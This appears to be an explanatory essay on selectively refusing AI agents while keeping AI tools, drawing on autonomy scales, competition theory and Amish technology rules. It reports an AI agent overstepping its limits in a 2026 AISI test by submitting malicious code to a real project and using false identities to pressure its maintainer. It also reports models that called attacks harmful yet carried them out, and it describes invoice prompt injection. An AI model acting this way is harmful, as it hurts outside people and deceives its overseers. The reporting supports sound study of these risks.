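# Can societies refuse AI agents while keeping AI tools?

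## What it means to refuse AI agents and keep AI tools

AI agents are computer systems that pursue a goal over many steps and act through software, accounts or machines without a person approving each step. Most run on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from enormous amounts of text and produce text in reply. A chatbot on its own only replies, while an agent built on the same model can send an email, change a file or buy a ticket. Companies began selling agents widely in 2024 and 2025, and some people would like to refuse them while keeping AI tools that answer, draft and analyse.

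Refusing AI agents while keeping AI tools would be a selective refusal, in which a group deliberately does without one technology, or one use of it, but keeps using closely related ones. Groups have selectively refused guns, nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and some of these refusals lasted much longer than others. For AI, the outcome is uncertain because of competitive pressure, the loss a refuser suffers when rivals use what it refuses. A firm that pays clerks for work its competitor gives to software may lose customers, and a country full of such firms may become poorer than its neighbours. Whether a refusal of agents could survive that pressure depends first on what people would be refusing, and the meanings of "agent" and "tool" are less settled than they seem.

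### One payment, three assistants

A small building firm that owes a timber merchant £4,200 could use an AI assistant in three ways. In the first, the bookkeeper uploads the invoice and the assistant drafts a payment instruction with the payee, account number, amount and due date. She checks the draft, logs in to the bank and makes the payment herself. In the second, the assistant fills in the bank's payment form and she only has to click to approve it. In the third, the firm has told the assistant to pay valid invoices on time and given it a bank login with authority to pay. The assistant finds the invoice in the inbox, compares it with the order, sends the money and files the receipt, and the bookkeeper learns of the payment from the bank statement.

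The assistant that drafts is tool-like AI, a system that returns an answer, draft or analysis and leaves every action in the world to a person. The assistant that pays is agentic AI, or an AI agent. The assistant that waits for a click is a borderline case. It is tool-like as long as a person actually approves each payment, but it becomes an agent when one click covers two hundred invoices, or arguably when the bookkeeper stops reading what she approves.

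All three assistants may contain the same model. A language model takes in text and puts out text, so it cannot make a payment by itself. It becomes part of an agent through a scaffold, which is ordinary software that feeds the model results, carries out its outputs and calls it again. In the third version, the scaffold sends the model the firm's instruction and a list of available commands, such as reading the inbox or making a payment. The model's output names one of these commands. The scaffold runs the command, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, until an output marks the job as finished. If a programmer deletes the payment command from the list, the assistant goes back to drafting, even though the model is unchanged.

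Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found that nearly all relied on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini, which also power ordinary chatbots. Refusing agents therefore has to mean refusing certain things that people connect to models, rather than a particular kind of model. Any competent programmer can write a scaffold, the software that makes this connection.

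There is also no agreed definition of "agent" that a rule could adopt. Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare two industry definitions in *Defining AI Agents*. OpenAI's covers "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's requires the model to direct its own process and its use of other software. A program that pays every invoice under £5,000 by a fixed rule, and uses a language model only to read the figures, would arguably meet the first definition but not the second.

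To qualify for Staufer and colleagues' catalogue, a system must be autonomous, pursue complex goals (in practice, use other software at least three times without step-by-step instructions), be able to change things on a computer, and be general. The paying assistant meets the first three criteria. If it handles only invoices, however, it is not general, so a law that copied this test would not cover it. Chinese has several terms for these systems, which DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2025), from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, sorts into two groups. One is built on *dàilǐ*, a proxy who acts for somebody, and the other stresses independence and includes *zhìnéngtǐ*, an intelligent entity. The drafters of a treaty against agents would have to specify which meaning they intended.

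### Degrees of autonomy

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely to today's levels of driving automation. Two recent scales apply the idea to AI agents. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang grade an agent by the role it leaves to its user. In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil grade it by what the organisation allows it to do.

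| Level | Role left to the user | What the organisation allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator, who directs the work | Small tasks on command |
| 2 | Collaborator, who shares the work | Advice, with people carrying it out |
| 3 | Consultant, who gives feedback | Action under supervision |
| 4 | Approver, who signs off or removes obstacles | Action towards set goals, without approval of steps |
| 5 | Observer, who can only watch or switch off | Authority to decide within a written policy |

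Feng and colleagues sketch how one agent, with the same model, software and request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI), would work at each level of autonomy. At the first level, the user plans the research and the agent summarises pages when asked. At the fifth, the agent delivers a finished report. The model's ability is the same throughout, so they treat autonomy as a choice that designers make. They also propose certificates that would state the highest level at which an agent may run. A developer who gave the agent new software to control would have to renew the certificate, because the old one described a different system.

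The ExxonMobil scale rests on a comparison with employees, who may be able to do a job and still need approval before spending money. Zheng and colleagues treat a system's capability as the limit on what an organisation could sensibly permit it to do, and risk and accountability determine how far below that limit the organisation keeps it. They describe a data engineering agent that their company rated as highly capable but deliberately confined to a lower level. Much depends on whether people can undo a mistake. Programmers can reverse an agent's change to a stored software project, but nobody can take back a wrong command to a chemical process. A transfer to a fraudster's account is also hard to reverse.

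The payment that waits for a click shows that assigning a level may not resolve much. The ExxonMobil criteria put it at level 3. Judged by the user's role, the same click could be level 1 if the bookkeeper chose the invoice and told the assistant to prepare it, or level 4 if the software made all the choices and only needed her approval at the end. Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping" by users who have stopped paying attention. They add that if an agent needs only a simple approval before it can earn money, its risks resemble those of an agent that needs no approval.

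Because ability is separate from permission, anyone who refuses AI agents but keeps the tools still has a model that could do the refused task, and merely withholds the bank login. This is awkward because the refusal can be reversed quickly. The building firm could go from the first assistant to the third in an afternoon, whereas a country without nuclear power stations needs years to build one.

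### Why refuse agents, and why want them

Staufer and colleagues observe that a chatbot usually does harm when somebody acts on its output, whereas an agent can do harm directly. For example, a bookkeeper can catch a false invoice if an assistant only drafts payments, but if the assistant also makes them, a fraudster has to fool only the software. The invoice can contain hidden text that the model treats as an instruction, a trick known as prompt injection. The danger is greater if the agent has access to stored passwords.

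Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. When software only advises, the person who takes the advice makes the decision. According to Zheng and colleagues, once software acts unsupervised, failures more often stem from the goals and limits that somebody wrote beforehand, and at the top level from the organisation's choice to delegate at all. The bookkeeper also objects that the third assistant does what was left of her job. The broadest worry is loss of control, in which capable agents pursue goals in ways that people don't foresee and can't stop. Feng and colleagues cite researchers who conclude that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, which is a clear case of selective refusal.

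Some of these objections also apply to tools. Bookkeepers may lose their jobs if a drafting assistant lets one of them do the work of three, and bad advice from a tool can lead a person to a bad decision. The argument for drawing the line at agents seems weakest on employment and strongest on security and control, where the risk depends on the system's power to act directly.

People want agents because they save time and money. The building firm would want the third assistant for the same reasons, since it pays at night, during holidays and in time for the early-payment discount. In a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in mid-2025, 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. Staufer and colleagues, who report the figure, warn that such surveys are prone to hype and conflicts of interest. Agents could also improve access to services. Someone who can't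 get through an official website because of poor eyesight or impatience gains little from a perfect draft of a form that she can't submit.

Refusing AI agents while keeping AI tools has become more attractive as agents have become more capable. In late 2026, agents operate web browsers, office programs and programming tools, alone or in large teams, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also sometimes do things nobody asked them to do.

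### The July 2026 test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a serious example in its own work. It had set seven models a security challenge on simulated computer networks, with 122 runs in total. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. They occurred in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and created false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

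The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately left the internet open and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, so the agent did not break out of anything. In some runs, a faulty task description implied that no permitted solution existed. Nobody had told the agent to leave outsiders alone. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings. Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that this case and recent ones at AI companies had different causes but shared one failure, that nobody was monitoring the tests.

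Even so, the episode is relevant to the difference between tools and agents. AISI had given the agent internet access so it could download software for its task, but the same connection let it register accounts, post code and send messages, and so affect other people. Read-only access, which lets software see data but not change anything or start a transaction, would have stopped the agent from posting.

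In a follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation and also questioned the model about it directly. Mythos 5 often answered that an attack would harm real people, but often attacked anyway when it resumed the task. Most of the other models tested showed a similar gap between answers and actions. A model's sensible answers as a tool are therefore poor evidence of how it will act as an agent, and years of good experience with chatbots would not by themselves justify giving an agent the bank login.

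Supporters of refusal can reasonably cite all this, but supporters of agents can reply that AISI responded with tighter network controls and live monitoring, and kept testing agents.

### Who does the refusing

A bookkeeper can decide on her own not to let an agent pay her household bills. Her firm can withhold its bank login from all software and discipline any employee who hands it over. A community, such as a church or a profession, can make the same rule for members across many firms, though the rule depends on their wanting to remain members. A state can order banks to reject any payment that no human has approved, and some restrictions on agents were already in force in 2026. Such an order applies to every firm in the country, so domestic rivals all lose the advantage of using agents, while foreign firms keep it. If every country refused agents, no foreign firm would have that advantage,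 provided that governments kept to the refusal and could check on one another.

Success at one of these scales is weak evidence about the next. A household that lives without agents for ten years shows that some people can willingly accept the disadvantages, but not that a state could hold a million unwilling firms to the same rule. Small groups that refuse agents can also get the benefits of agents from outside, which a whole world could not do. The building firm, for example, may forbid agents in its own office and buy cheaper timber from a merchant who uses them. This leakage makes a refusal easier to live with but less complete.

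### Five questions for every case

No society has a long record of refusing AI agents, so most of the evidence must come from other technologies and older kinds of automation. These cases differ widely, and five questions help compare them.

1. What did the group refuse, and what related thing did it keep? The firm that keeps the drafting assistant keeps almost everything the paying assistant consists of. A group that gave up a whole technology, with all its relatives, faced a different and perhaps simpler task.

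2. How strong was the temptation? Restraint means forgoing or limiting something that an actor has both the means and an incentive to use. A firm with six invoices a month gives up very little by paying them by hand, and its steadfastness says little about a firm with sixty thousand.

3. Who enforced the limit? It may have been the bookkeeper's conscience, her employer, the bank or a regulator. Each of them sees different things and can punish different people, and a bank that controls the logins can hold thousands of firms to a limit that none of them would keep alone.

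4. How long did the limit hold? The years that count are those in which the temptation was present. Five years of refusal while competitors grow rich on the technology are better evidence than thirty years in which it barely worked.

5. What ended or weakened it? An open repeal has a date. Erosion, the gradual weakening of a limit through exceptions, reinterpretation or non-enforcement, is harder to see. The firm lets the assistant pay bills under £50 on its own, and a year later bills under £500. Then one click in the morning covers the whole day's payments, and the rule that a person must approve every payment is still in the staff handbook.

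## Theory: when competition breaks restraint and when restraint holds

A rule in a staff handbook may fade because nobody cares about it, or because the firm loses business by keeping it. Many people think competition always ends such restraint eventually, because anyone who refuses a useful technology will either give in or lose out to somebody who uses it. This belief is a form of technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society more than society shapes technology. Scholars mostly use the term as a criticism, but two versions of the idea are precise enough to test.

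### The argument that refusal cannot last

The political scientist Allan Dafoe set out one theory of how competition limits a society's choices in "On Technological Determinism" (2015), under the name military-economic adaptationism. Societies adopt tools and institutions for many reasons, including religion and habit, but they also compete for wealth and military power. A society whose choices weaken it tends to copy its rivals or fall under their influence. After enough time, the choices that remain are mostly those that help a society compete, whether or not anybody liked them. Dafoe thinks the scale of analysis matters a great deal. Over a few years in one town, people do decide how to use machines, and the constraint appears only across many societies and long periods.

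The other version is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless research effectively stops, humanity will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities" that some possible technology could provide. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) gives two ways this could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult ever to develop, or people might never develop it even though research continues elsewhere. Bostrom also points out that obtaining a capability does not imply using it. For AI agents, that qualification matters more than the conjecture, because the capability already exists and people who refuse agents are deciding whether to use it.

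Dafoe's argument applies only if the refused technology gives an advantage, competition is intense, competitors cannot tolerate falling behind, and no authority can bind them all.

Those who refuse AI agents keep AI tools, so they give up only the advantage that agents have over tools. If a bookkeeper needs one minute to check and send each payment that an AI assistant has drafted, a firm with 60,000 invoices a year spends 1,000 hours a year on this, somewhat more than half of one clerk's working year. A firm with six invoices a month spends just over an hour a year. The competitive pressure to adopt agents depends on the size of this advantage, which productivity studies have to measure.

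The claim about competition has some statistical support. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, followed twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They measured how concentrated the world's military, industrial and demographic resources were in a few states, on the theory that governments feel less threatened when power is concentrated. When concentration was one standard deviation below average, use of the technologies per person grew by about 5.6% a year instead of 4.26%. The relationship was about a fifth stronger when they left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little help against a foreign threat. Sweden illustrates the mechanism. Its parliament had rejected state funding for railways for more than 25 years when the Crimean War broke out in 1853, and supporters then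 won the argument by presenting railways as a matter of defence.

This is good evidence that rivalry speeds up adoption, but weaker evidence that refusal must fail, because the twenty technologies were ones that many countries had come to use widely. A technology that most countries had refused is unlikely to have entered the sample. Milner and Solstad also stress that industries and workers who stand to lose from a new technology often persuade governments to block it, so domestic politics can counteract the pressure from rivalry.

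Whether a country can tolerate falling behind depends on how far behind it falls. If refusing agents lowered its growth by half a percentage point a year, after thirty years it would be about 14% poorer than a neighbour that started equally rich, which people might accept to keep something they valued. If the loss were three points a year, the country would be nearly 60% poorer and might struggle to defend itself. Firms can tolerate less of a disadvantage, since a company whose costs are a few per cent too high can go bankrupt within a year or two.

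However, a state can hold all its firms to the same limit, but only if it can make breaking that limit unprofitable. No authority above states can do the same to them, so the determinist argument is stronger for competition between countries than for competition within one.

### How large a penalty must be

Suppose a company gains *g* dollars a year by secretly using agents where the law forbids them. The regulator catches the company with probability *p*, and the company then pays a penalty *F*. The expected penalty is *pF*, so a company that cares only about money will obey the law only if *pF* exceeds *g*. If, for illustration, *g* is $2 million and *p* is 0.2, the penalty has to exceed $10 million.

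If the gain doubles every year, the penalty must double too, to more than $20 million after one year and $320 million after five. Catching more offenders helps only for a while. With the penalty fixed at $10 million, the regulator would need to catch more than 40% of offenders after the first doubling and more than 80% after the second. After the third, the gain would be $16 million, and companies would cheat even if they were certain to pay. If a legislature writes a fixed fine into a law on a fast-improving technology, the fine will eventually stop deterring companies.

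A company also can't pay a fine larger than what it owns, and losing business can punish it more heavily. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models developers who may skip safety precautions to go faster. If customers find out, they stop buying, and the developer earns nothing. In the example, a company caught breaking the limit would lose its ordinary profit as well as the $2 million. At a 20% risk of exposure, it would keep to the limit only if its ordinary profit were above $8 million. An established bank easily meets that condition, but a start-up with no profits does not.

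The formula leaves out people who obey a rule because they think they should, and a smaller penalty is enough for them. It also treats the gain as fixed, although a company's gain from agents depends on whether its rivals use them.

### Two games

In a hypothetical market, two construction companies bid for the same contracts. If only one uses agents, it wins work from the other. If both do, they pass most of the savings on to customers, and both pay for occasional frauds and errors. The table gives invented annual profits in millions of dollars, with the first company's profit listed first.

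| What the companies do | Without a rule | With a shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both refuse agents | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Only the first uses agents | 12, 6 | 9, 6 |
| Only the second uses agents | 6, 12 | 6, 9 |
| Both use agents | 8, 8 | 6.5, 6.5 |

Without a rule, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each company earns $2 million more by using agents, whether its rival refuses them ($12 million instead of $10 million) or uses them ($8 million instead of $6 million). Both therefore use agents and earn $8 million each, although each would have earned $10 million if both had refused.

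The rule in the last column sets a $15 million penalty for using agents. Inspectors catch a company with probability 0.2 if it is the only one using them. If both companies use them, inspectors must divide their attention, and the probability falls to 0.1 for each. The expected penalty is therefore $3 million for a company that uses agents alone and $1.5 million for each if both do. A company whose rival refuses agents does better by refusing too (10 against 9), while a company whose rival uses them does better by using them (6.5 against 6). This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, in which each side wants to refuse as long as it is confident that the other will. With a penalty below $10 million, the game would remain a prisoner's dilemma. With one above $20 million, refusing would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

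With many companies, the assurance game has a tipping point. Suppose a hundred companies face the same $15 million penalty, and inspectors can catch four offenders a year. If ten companies cheat, each has a 40% chance of paying, and the expected penalty of $6 million outweighs the $2 million gain. If forty cheat, the chance falls to 10%, the expected penalty falls to $1.5 million, and cheating becomes profitable. The limit sustains itself as long as fewer than thirty companies break it. If the gain doubles to $4 million, the tipping point falls to fifteen.

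Expectations can therefore decide the outcome. A manager who believes that everybody will soon use agents has a reason to start now, and if enough managers act on that belief, it comes true. Dotson (2015), in *From Technological Determinism to Permissionless Innovation*, studies how citizens come to see certain technologies as obligatory or unavoidable, and treats that belief as a barrier to democratic control. Changing the belief could be enough to preserve restraint in an assurance game, though it would achieve little in a prisoner's dilemma.

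Companies that compete year after year can also hold one another to a limit without an inspector. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) analyses the grim trigger strategy, in which each side cooperates until the other defects and then never cooperates again. With the profits in the table and no rule, a company that starts using agents earns 12 for one year and 8 in every later year, instead of a steady 10. The company does better by refusing if it values next year's profit at least half as much as this year's. If the rival needs two years to notice, that threshold rises to about 70%. The strategy fails if everybody knows which year is the last, because nobody has a reason to cooperate in that year, so nobody has a reason to cooperate in the year before, and so on back to the start. Competition law in many places also forbids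 rivals to agree to hold back technical development.

### Races between states and laboratories

Most formal work on AI and competition concerns the race to build the most powerful systems. Abraham and colleagues model two countries trying to develop artificial general intelligence, AI able to replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country either keeps a baseline pace or accelerates by spending less on safety. The winner receives *A* and the loser *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country still wins with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss *c*, which represents dangers such as losing control of the system.

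Accelerating against a slower rival raises a country's expected reward by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is greater than the shared cost *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in an assurance game, because neither wants to be the one that causes the danger. Suppose winning is worth 100 (*A*), losing is worth 20 (*B*), and the slower country has a one-in-four chance of winning (*x*). The gain from accelerating is then 20, so a shared cost of 15 produces a prisoner's dilemma and a shared cost of 25 produces an assurance game.

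*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar result for superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. If a rival has paused, building alone could lead to victory or disaster. Someone who considers disaster nine times as bad as victory is good should pause too if the probability of disaster is above 10%. This threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, because a rival that has paused cannot win. One reader objected that the leaders who decide may value victory very highly, for instance if they expect superintelligence to save them from dying of old age, which would raise the threshold.

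Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual case for racing undermines itself. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race risks war between great powers as well as loss of control, so states that want to survive should prefer to cooperate. Likewise, in Fudenberg and Koh's (2026) model, as summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), perpetual racing can be sustained when risk is low but not when it is high.

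All these results assume that the race endangers the racers themselves. That assumption fits the fear of losing control of very capable agents, provided that governments believe in the danger, but it fits ordinary business badly. A company that lets software pay its invoices brings no disaster on itself, and the harm falls largely on the bookkeeper it dismisses. The prisoner's dilemma is a more plausible starting point for limits meant to protect jobs, and somebody has to enforce those limits.

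An earlier model shows how competition can weaken a precaution without anyone abandoning it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. All teams have the same enmity, *e*, which measures how much they mind losing. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who succeeds, and at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

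When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), or full safety if that exceeds 1. With *μ* and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a level of one half and the chance of disaster is 50%; with five teams it is 80%. If *μ* stays at 1 but enmity falls to one half, two teams choose full safety. Safety is therefore higher with fewer teams, less enmity (lower *e*), and a technology in which skill counts for more relative to risk-taking (higher *μ*).

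If each of the two hostile teams learns its own capability, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows it is weak takes greater risks. The chance is also 67% if each knows the other's capability. These results seem to count against openness, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to hold back. The models describe different situations, and neither settles how much rivals should reveal. For a limit on agents, it would probably be safest to let rivals check whether a company complies without showing them how good its agents are.

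People in a laboratory behave partly as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race. They tended to copy their opponent's previous move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. If companies behave the same way, the first to break a limit on agents will tend to be the ones losing customers, and others will copy them. However, the game was idealised and had no regulators, reputations or colleagues who might object.

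### How groups keep their own rules

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom examined pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems whose users had managed a shared resource themselves, in some places for centuries, although simple theory predicted that each user would take too much. She identified eight features that the lasting arrangements tended to share, which she called design principles.

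| Design principle | What it could mean for a limit on agents |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows which firms and tasks the limit covers |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Payments and chemical plants have different rules |
| A say for those who live under the rules | Firms and bookkeepers can propose changes |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Members of the trade inspect one another's systems |
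| Graduated sanctions | A first offence brings a warning, and repeated offences bring expulsion |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | A panel quickly decides whether one click can approve two hundred invoices |
| Outside recognition of the right to make rules | The state allows a profession to forbid agents |
| Nested organisation for large systems | Local bodies handle cases within national rules |

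Ostrom's graduated sanctions seem to conflict with the penalty formula, which calls for a fine larger than *g*/*p*, because many of the communities she studied charged first offenders very little. She explained this largely by conditional cooperation. People keep a rule when they see that most others keep it, and an offender who is fined even a little learns that somebody is watching. In effect, these communities were playing an assurance game, and the small fines helped maintain members' confidence that others would keep the rule.

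Restraint is also more likely to hold when a breach is easy to see. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Neighbours could check this by counting cows. It would be much harder to check whether a person or a program made a firm's payments.

Another difference is that herders have a personal interest in the rule, since they lose their own grazing if they help to ruin the pasture. Construction companies have no such interest in keeping bookkeepers employed, though they may have one in a payment system that fraudsters can't easily exploit. The communities Ostrom studied were also mostly small, and their members expected to deal with one another for life. Her principles seem most promising for a church or a profession, and less so for a market that strangers can enter quickly.

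### When to draw the line, and where

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a timing problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can easily change its course but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. A government that had banned AI assistants that make payments in 2020 would have been guessing. One that waits until firms have dismissed their bookkeepers and rebuilt their accounts around agents will know much more, but it will face a larger *g* and better-organised opponents.

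Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can correct later. On that test, refusing agents looks fairly good, because a firm can lift its refusal quickly but may need years to train new bookkeepers after replacing its old ones with agents. The opposing argument is that refusers gain little experience with agents, which delays learning what they need to know to decide well. They can learn from places that allow agents, as long as some places still do.

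Where to draw the line is a separate problem, and the economist Thomas Schelling's work on limited war offers an answer. *Arms and Influence* (1966) argues that enemies can observe a limit such as "no gas" without discussing it, while "some gas" would leave them to work out how much, where and in what circumstances. Parties who can't negotiate every step need a stopping place that each can recognise and expects the other to recognise. Differences of kind provide one. Points on a scale usually don't, because once somebody has moved the limit, there is no obvious reason to stop at the new point.

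By this reasoning, "no software may hold a bank login with authority to pay" should last longer than "software may pay bills under £50", because any argument for £50 works almost as well for £60. The five-level scales of autonomy are useful to engineers, but a legislature that drew a line between any two levels would have little reason to keep it there. But a clear line also forbids harmless things. A firm that can't let software renew a £12 subscription will ask for an exception, and each sensible exception makes the line less clear.

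### What only real cases can settle

Under the same equations, a limit on agents can hold or collapse, depending on numbers that theory can't provide. A regulator can set *F*, but *p* depends on how well inspectors can recognise an agent, and *g* depends on how much better agents are than the tools that refusers keep. Theory also can't establish whether governments believe in a shared danger, or how many firms would keep to a limit out of conviction.

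Past refusals can help to tell the explanations apart. If a group kept a limit for decades despite strong temptation and small penalties, conviction or confidence in one another probably sustained it. If nearly everyone complied until inspections stopped and people broke the limit soon afterward, fear of the penalty had probably kept them in compliance. The cases hardest to reconcile with Dafoe's argument would be those in which a technology gave rivals a large advantage for a long time and the refusers neither adopted it nor disappeared.

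## Studies of communities: the Amish and Haredi Jews

The Amish, a Christian group in North America, have refused to own cars for about a century, while nearly all their neighbours came to own them. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates their number at 421,200, 32% more than in 2017. Outsiders rarely join, but Amish families have five or more children on average, and at least 85% of the children join the church as young adults.

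The estimate covers only groups that travel by horse and buggy, not related groups that drive, such as the Beachy Amish. Congregations that accept cars therefore drop out of the count, which makes the Amish refusal of cars look firmer than it has been. Even so, the groups that still refuse cars double in size about every twenty years.

Haredi Jews, who interpret Jewish law strictly, are another well-studied community. In Israel, many of them use a computer at work but carry a phone that can't go online. Like the Amish, they keep some devices and refuse closely related ones, as people would if they kept AI tools and refused agents.

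### How an Amish district decides

The Amish have no headquarters. Each of their 3,285 church districts, usually of 20 to 40 households, has its own Ordnung (German for "order"), a set of rules about dress, conduct and technology. Members pass the rules on by word of mouth and almost never write them down.

Twice a year, before communion, Amish church members review the Ordnung, their district's rules, and every baptised man and woman has an equal vote. In *You hold the whole world in your hand*, which draws on interviews with Amish people and visits to districts in three states, Nolt found that these meetings mostly reaffirm old customs, while members try out new devices between meetings. A carpenter might start using a device that no rule mentions. His neighbours discuss it, notice what nearby districts do and see how it affects his family. Months or years later, the district may accept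 the device or tell him to give it up. The bishop can't decide the matter alone, but he manages the agenda and can put off a vote or overlook what the carpenter is doing.

The Amish also learn from outsiders, who try each new technology first. *We’re becoming a bit more Amish*, from CSPO, a research centre at Arizona State University, describes the rest of society as the Amish's experiment.

In *The Riddle of Amish Culture* (2001), Donald Kraybill, a sociologist who spent decades among the Amish of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, describes how they punish offenders in steps. A church officer first visits the offender privately. If that fails, the offender may have to confess before the congregation, and somebody who still refuses to change faces excommunication. Members then shun that person, for example by not eating at the same table. The church can excommunicate only baptised adults, because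 only they have promised to keep the Ordnung. The steps closely match the graduated sanctions that Ostrom found in lasting village institutions, though the last one can divide a family and is far more severe than a fine.

### Telephones, cars and electricity

Amish households in Lancaster County installed telephones in the early 1900s. They disconnected the phones in 1910 after gossip over the lines led to a series of quarrels. Phones were still useful at times, so families put up shared booths at the ends of farm lanes. Anyone could walk to a booth to make a call, and no phone rang in the house during dinner. Businesses later moved their phones closer to the workshop. Nolt reports that some still advertise a "best time to call" of 6:30 to 7:00 in the morning, when the owner stands beside an outdoor phone. In upstate New York, members of the very strict Swartzentruber Amish won't speak into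 a phone at all and ask neighbours to call for them.

The Amish may hire a driver but may not own a car, a distinction outsiders often see as hypocritical. Kraybill explains in the Institute for Family Studies' *A Third Way* that the rule is meant to keep travel local and the community close-knit. It serves this purpose because people travel less when they have to find and pay a driver for every trip.

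Business owners stretch the distinction. Amish America's *Amish On Using High Tech* reprints an account of a construction company owner who owned trucks but did not drive them. According to Nolt, a company may operate well outside the Ordnung if a non-Amish partner holds 51% of it, because the Amish partner has given up control. By the same logic, an Amish builder with a 49% share could profit from AI agents that his own district forbids.

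Elizabethtown College's *Technology* (2013) explains that most Amish districts refuse electricity from the public grid but allow batteries, and that some allow solar panels. Families run refrigerators on propane, and carpenters power their tools with air compressed by an engine. The Amish don't object to electricity itself, but a family with sockets in every room can plug in a television or any other appliance without changing anything else in the house. A battery or gas line usually supplies an appliance the family has already decided to have.

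Inverters, which turn battery power into household current, weaken this arrangement. In a 2007 study, the social researcher Jameson Wetmore identified the danger that the same current could run a television or a computer, according to a summary on Peaceful Societies, a university website. A district that approves an inverter for a cash register has removed the main practical obstacle to using either device.

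### From farming to business

Population growth has pushed the Amish into work where these limits are a greater disadvantage. If a couple has five children and 85% stay in the church, about four remain. They can form two couples, who need two farms where their parents had one. In and around Lancaster County, young people who can't get land move away, take jobs or open businesses, according to Peaceful Societies (2017). Michigan Public (2013) reported that the move into business is one reason the Amish have begun to adopt technology faster. One deli owner told its reporter that he kept his accounts with paper and pencil and would love to have QuickBooks, an accounting program.

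The communication scholar Lindsay Ems studied this change in Indiana over three years for her book *Virtually Amish*. According to Nolt's (2023) review, she interviewed 35 Amish businesspeople, many of them also church leaders. Farmers and teenagers might have described the change differently.

In one settlement, about 100 construction crews left for work each day and needed telephones, but several ministers wanted members to give up the mobile phones many already carried. Ems describes the compromise, the black-box phone, in *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*. It is a landline telephone that connects to the mobile network through a box and draws power from a vehicle's cigarette lighter. The phone is awkward to carry and can't send texts or go online. The crew shares it, so other people hear the calls.

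Other inventions follow the same pattern. A Mennonite designed the Classic Word Processor in 2005. It is a computer that handles documents, spreadsheets and invoices but has no modem, sound or games. A furniture maker whose customers had moved their orders online receives their emails by fax through a service called PcFreeMail. This is slow, but it lets him stay in business without going online.

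The designers of these devices left out the parts that would make them objectionable, and an owner can't easily add them to turn, for example, a black-box phone into a smartphone. An AI assistant that drafts payments is more like an inverter, because its owner can turn it into an agent just by giving it a bank login.

These compromises have not kept smartphones out. Ems repeatedly met people who owned mobile phones against their church's rules, and one minister she knew well had a smartphone and a Facebook account. She thinks these members are not cheating but adapting the rules to their work through long conversations with their families and churches. That may be true, but an outsider has trouble telling a flexible rule from an abandoned one, and a limit has begun to weaken when many members privately ignore it.

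Smartphones are harder to control than cars partly because a phone fits in a pocket, while neighbours can see a car in the yard or a power line running to a house. CSPO says that people find it hard to follow rules when they can't be caught breaking them.

Scholars disagree about how much damage the phones will do. In Anabaptist World's *Tech-savvy Amish*, Ems is optimistic, while another researcher, Jantzi, thinks social media may prove a "fatal error" for Amish culture. The retention figure can't settle this yet, because smartphones spread after 2007 and children born that year are only now reaching the age at which they decide whether to join the church.

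There is also evidence that districts can give up a technology their members already use. In Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania, Nolt visited districts where members had replaced their mobile phones with a box that connects an ordinary cordless handset to the mobile network. The box carries the calls their businesses needed, but not texts or video.

### The kosher phone

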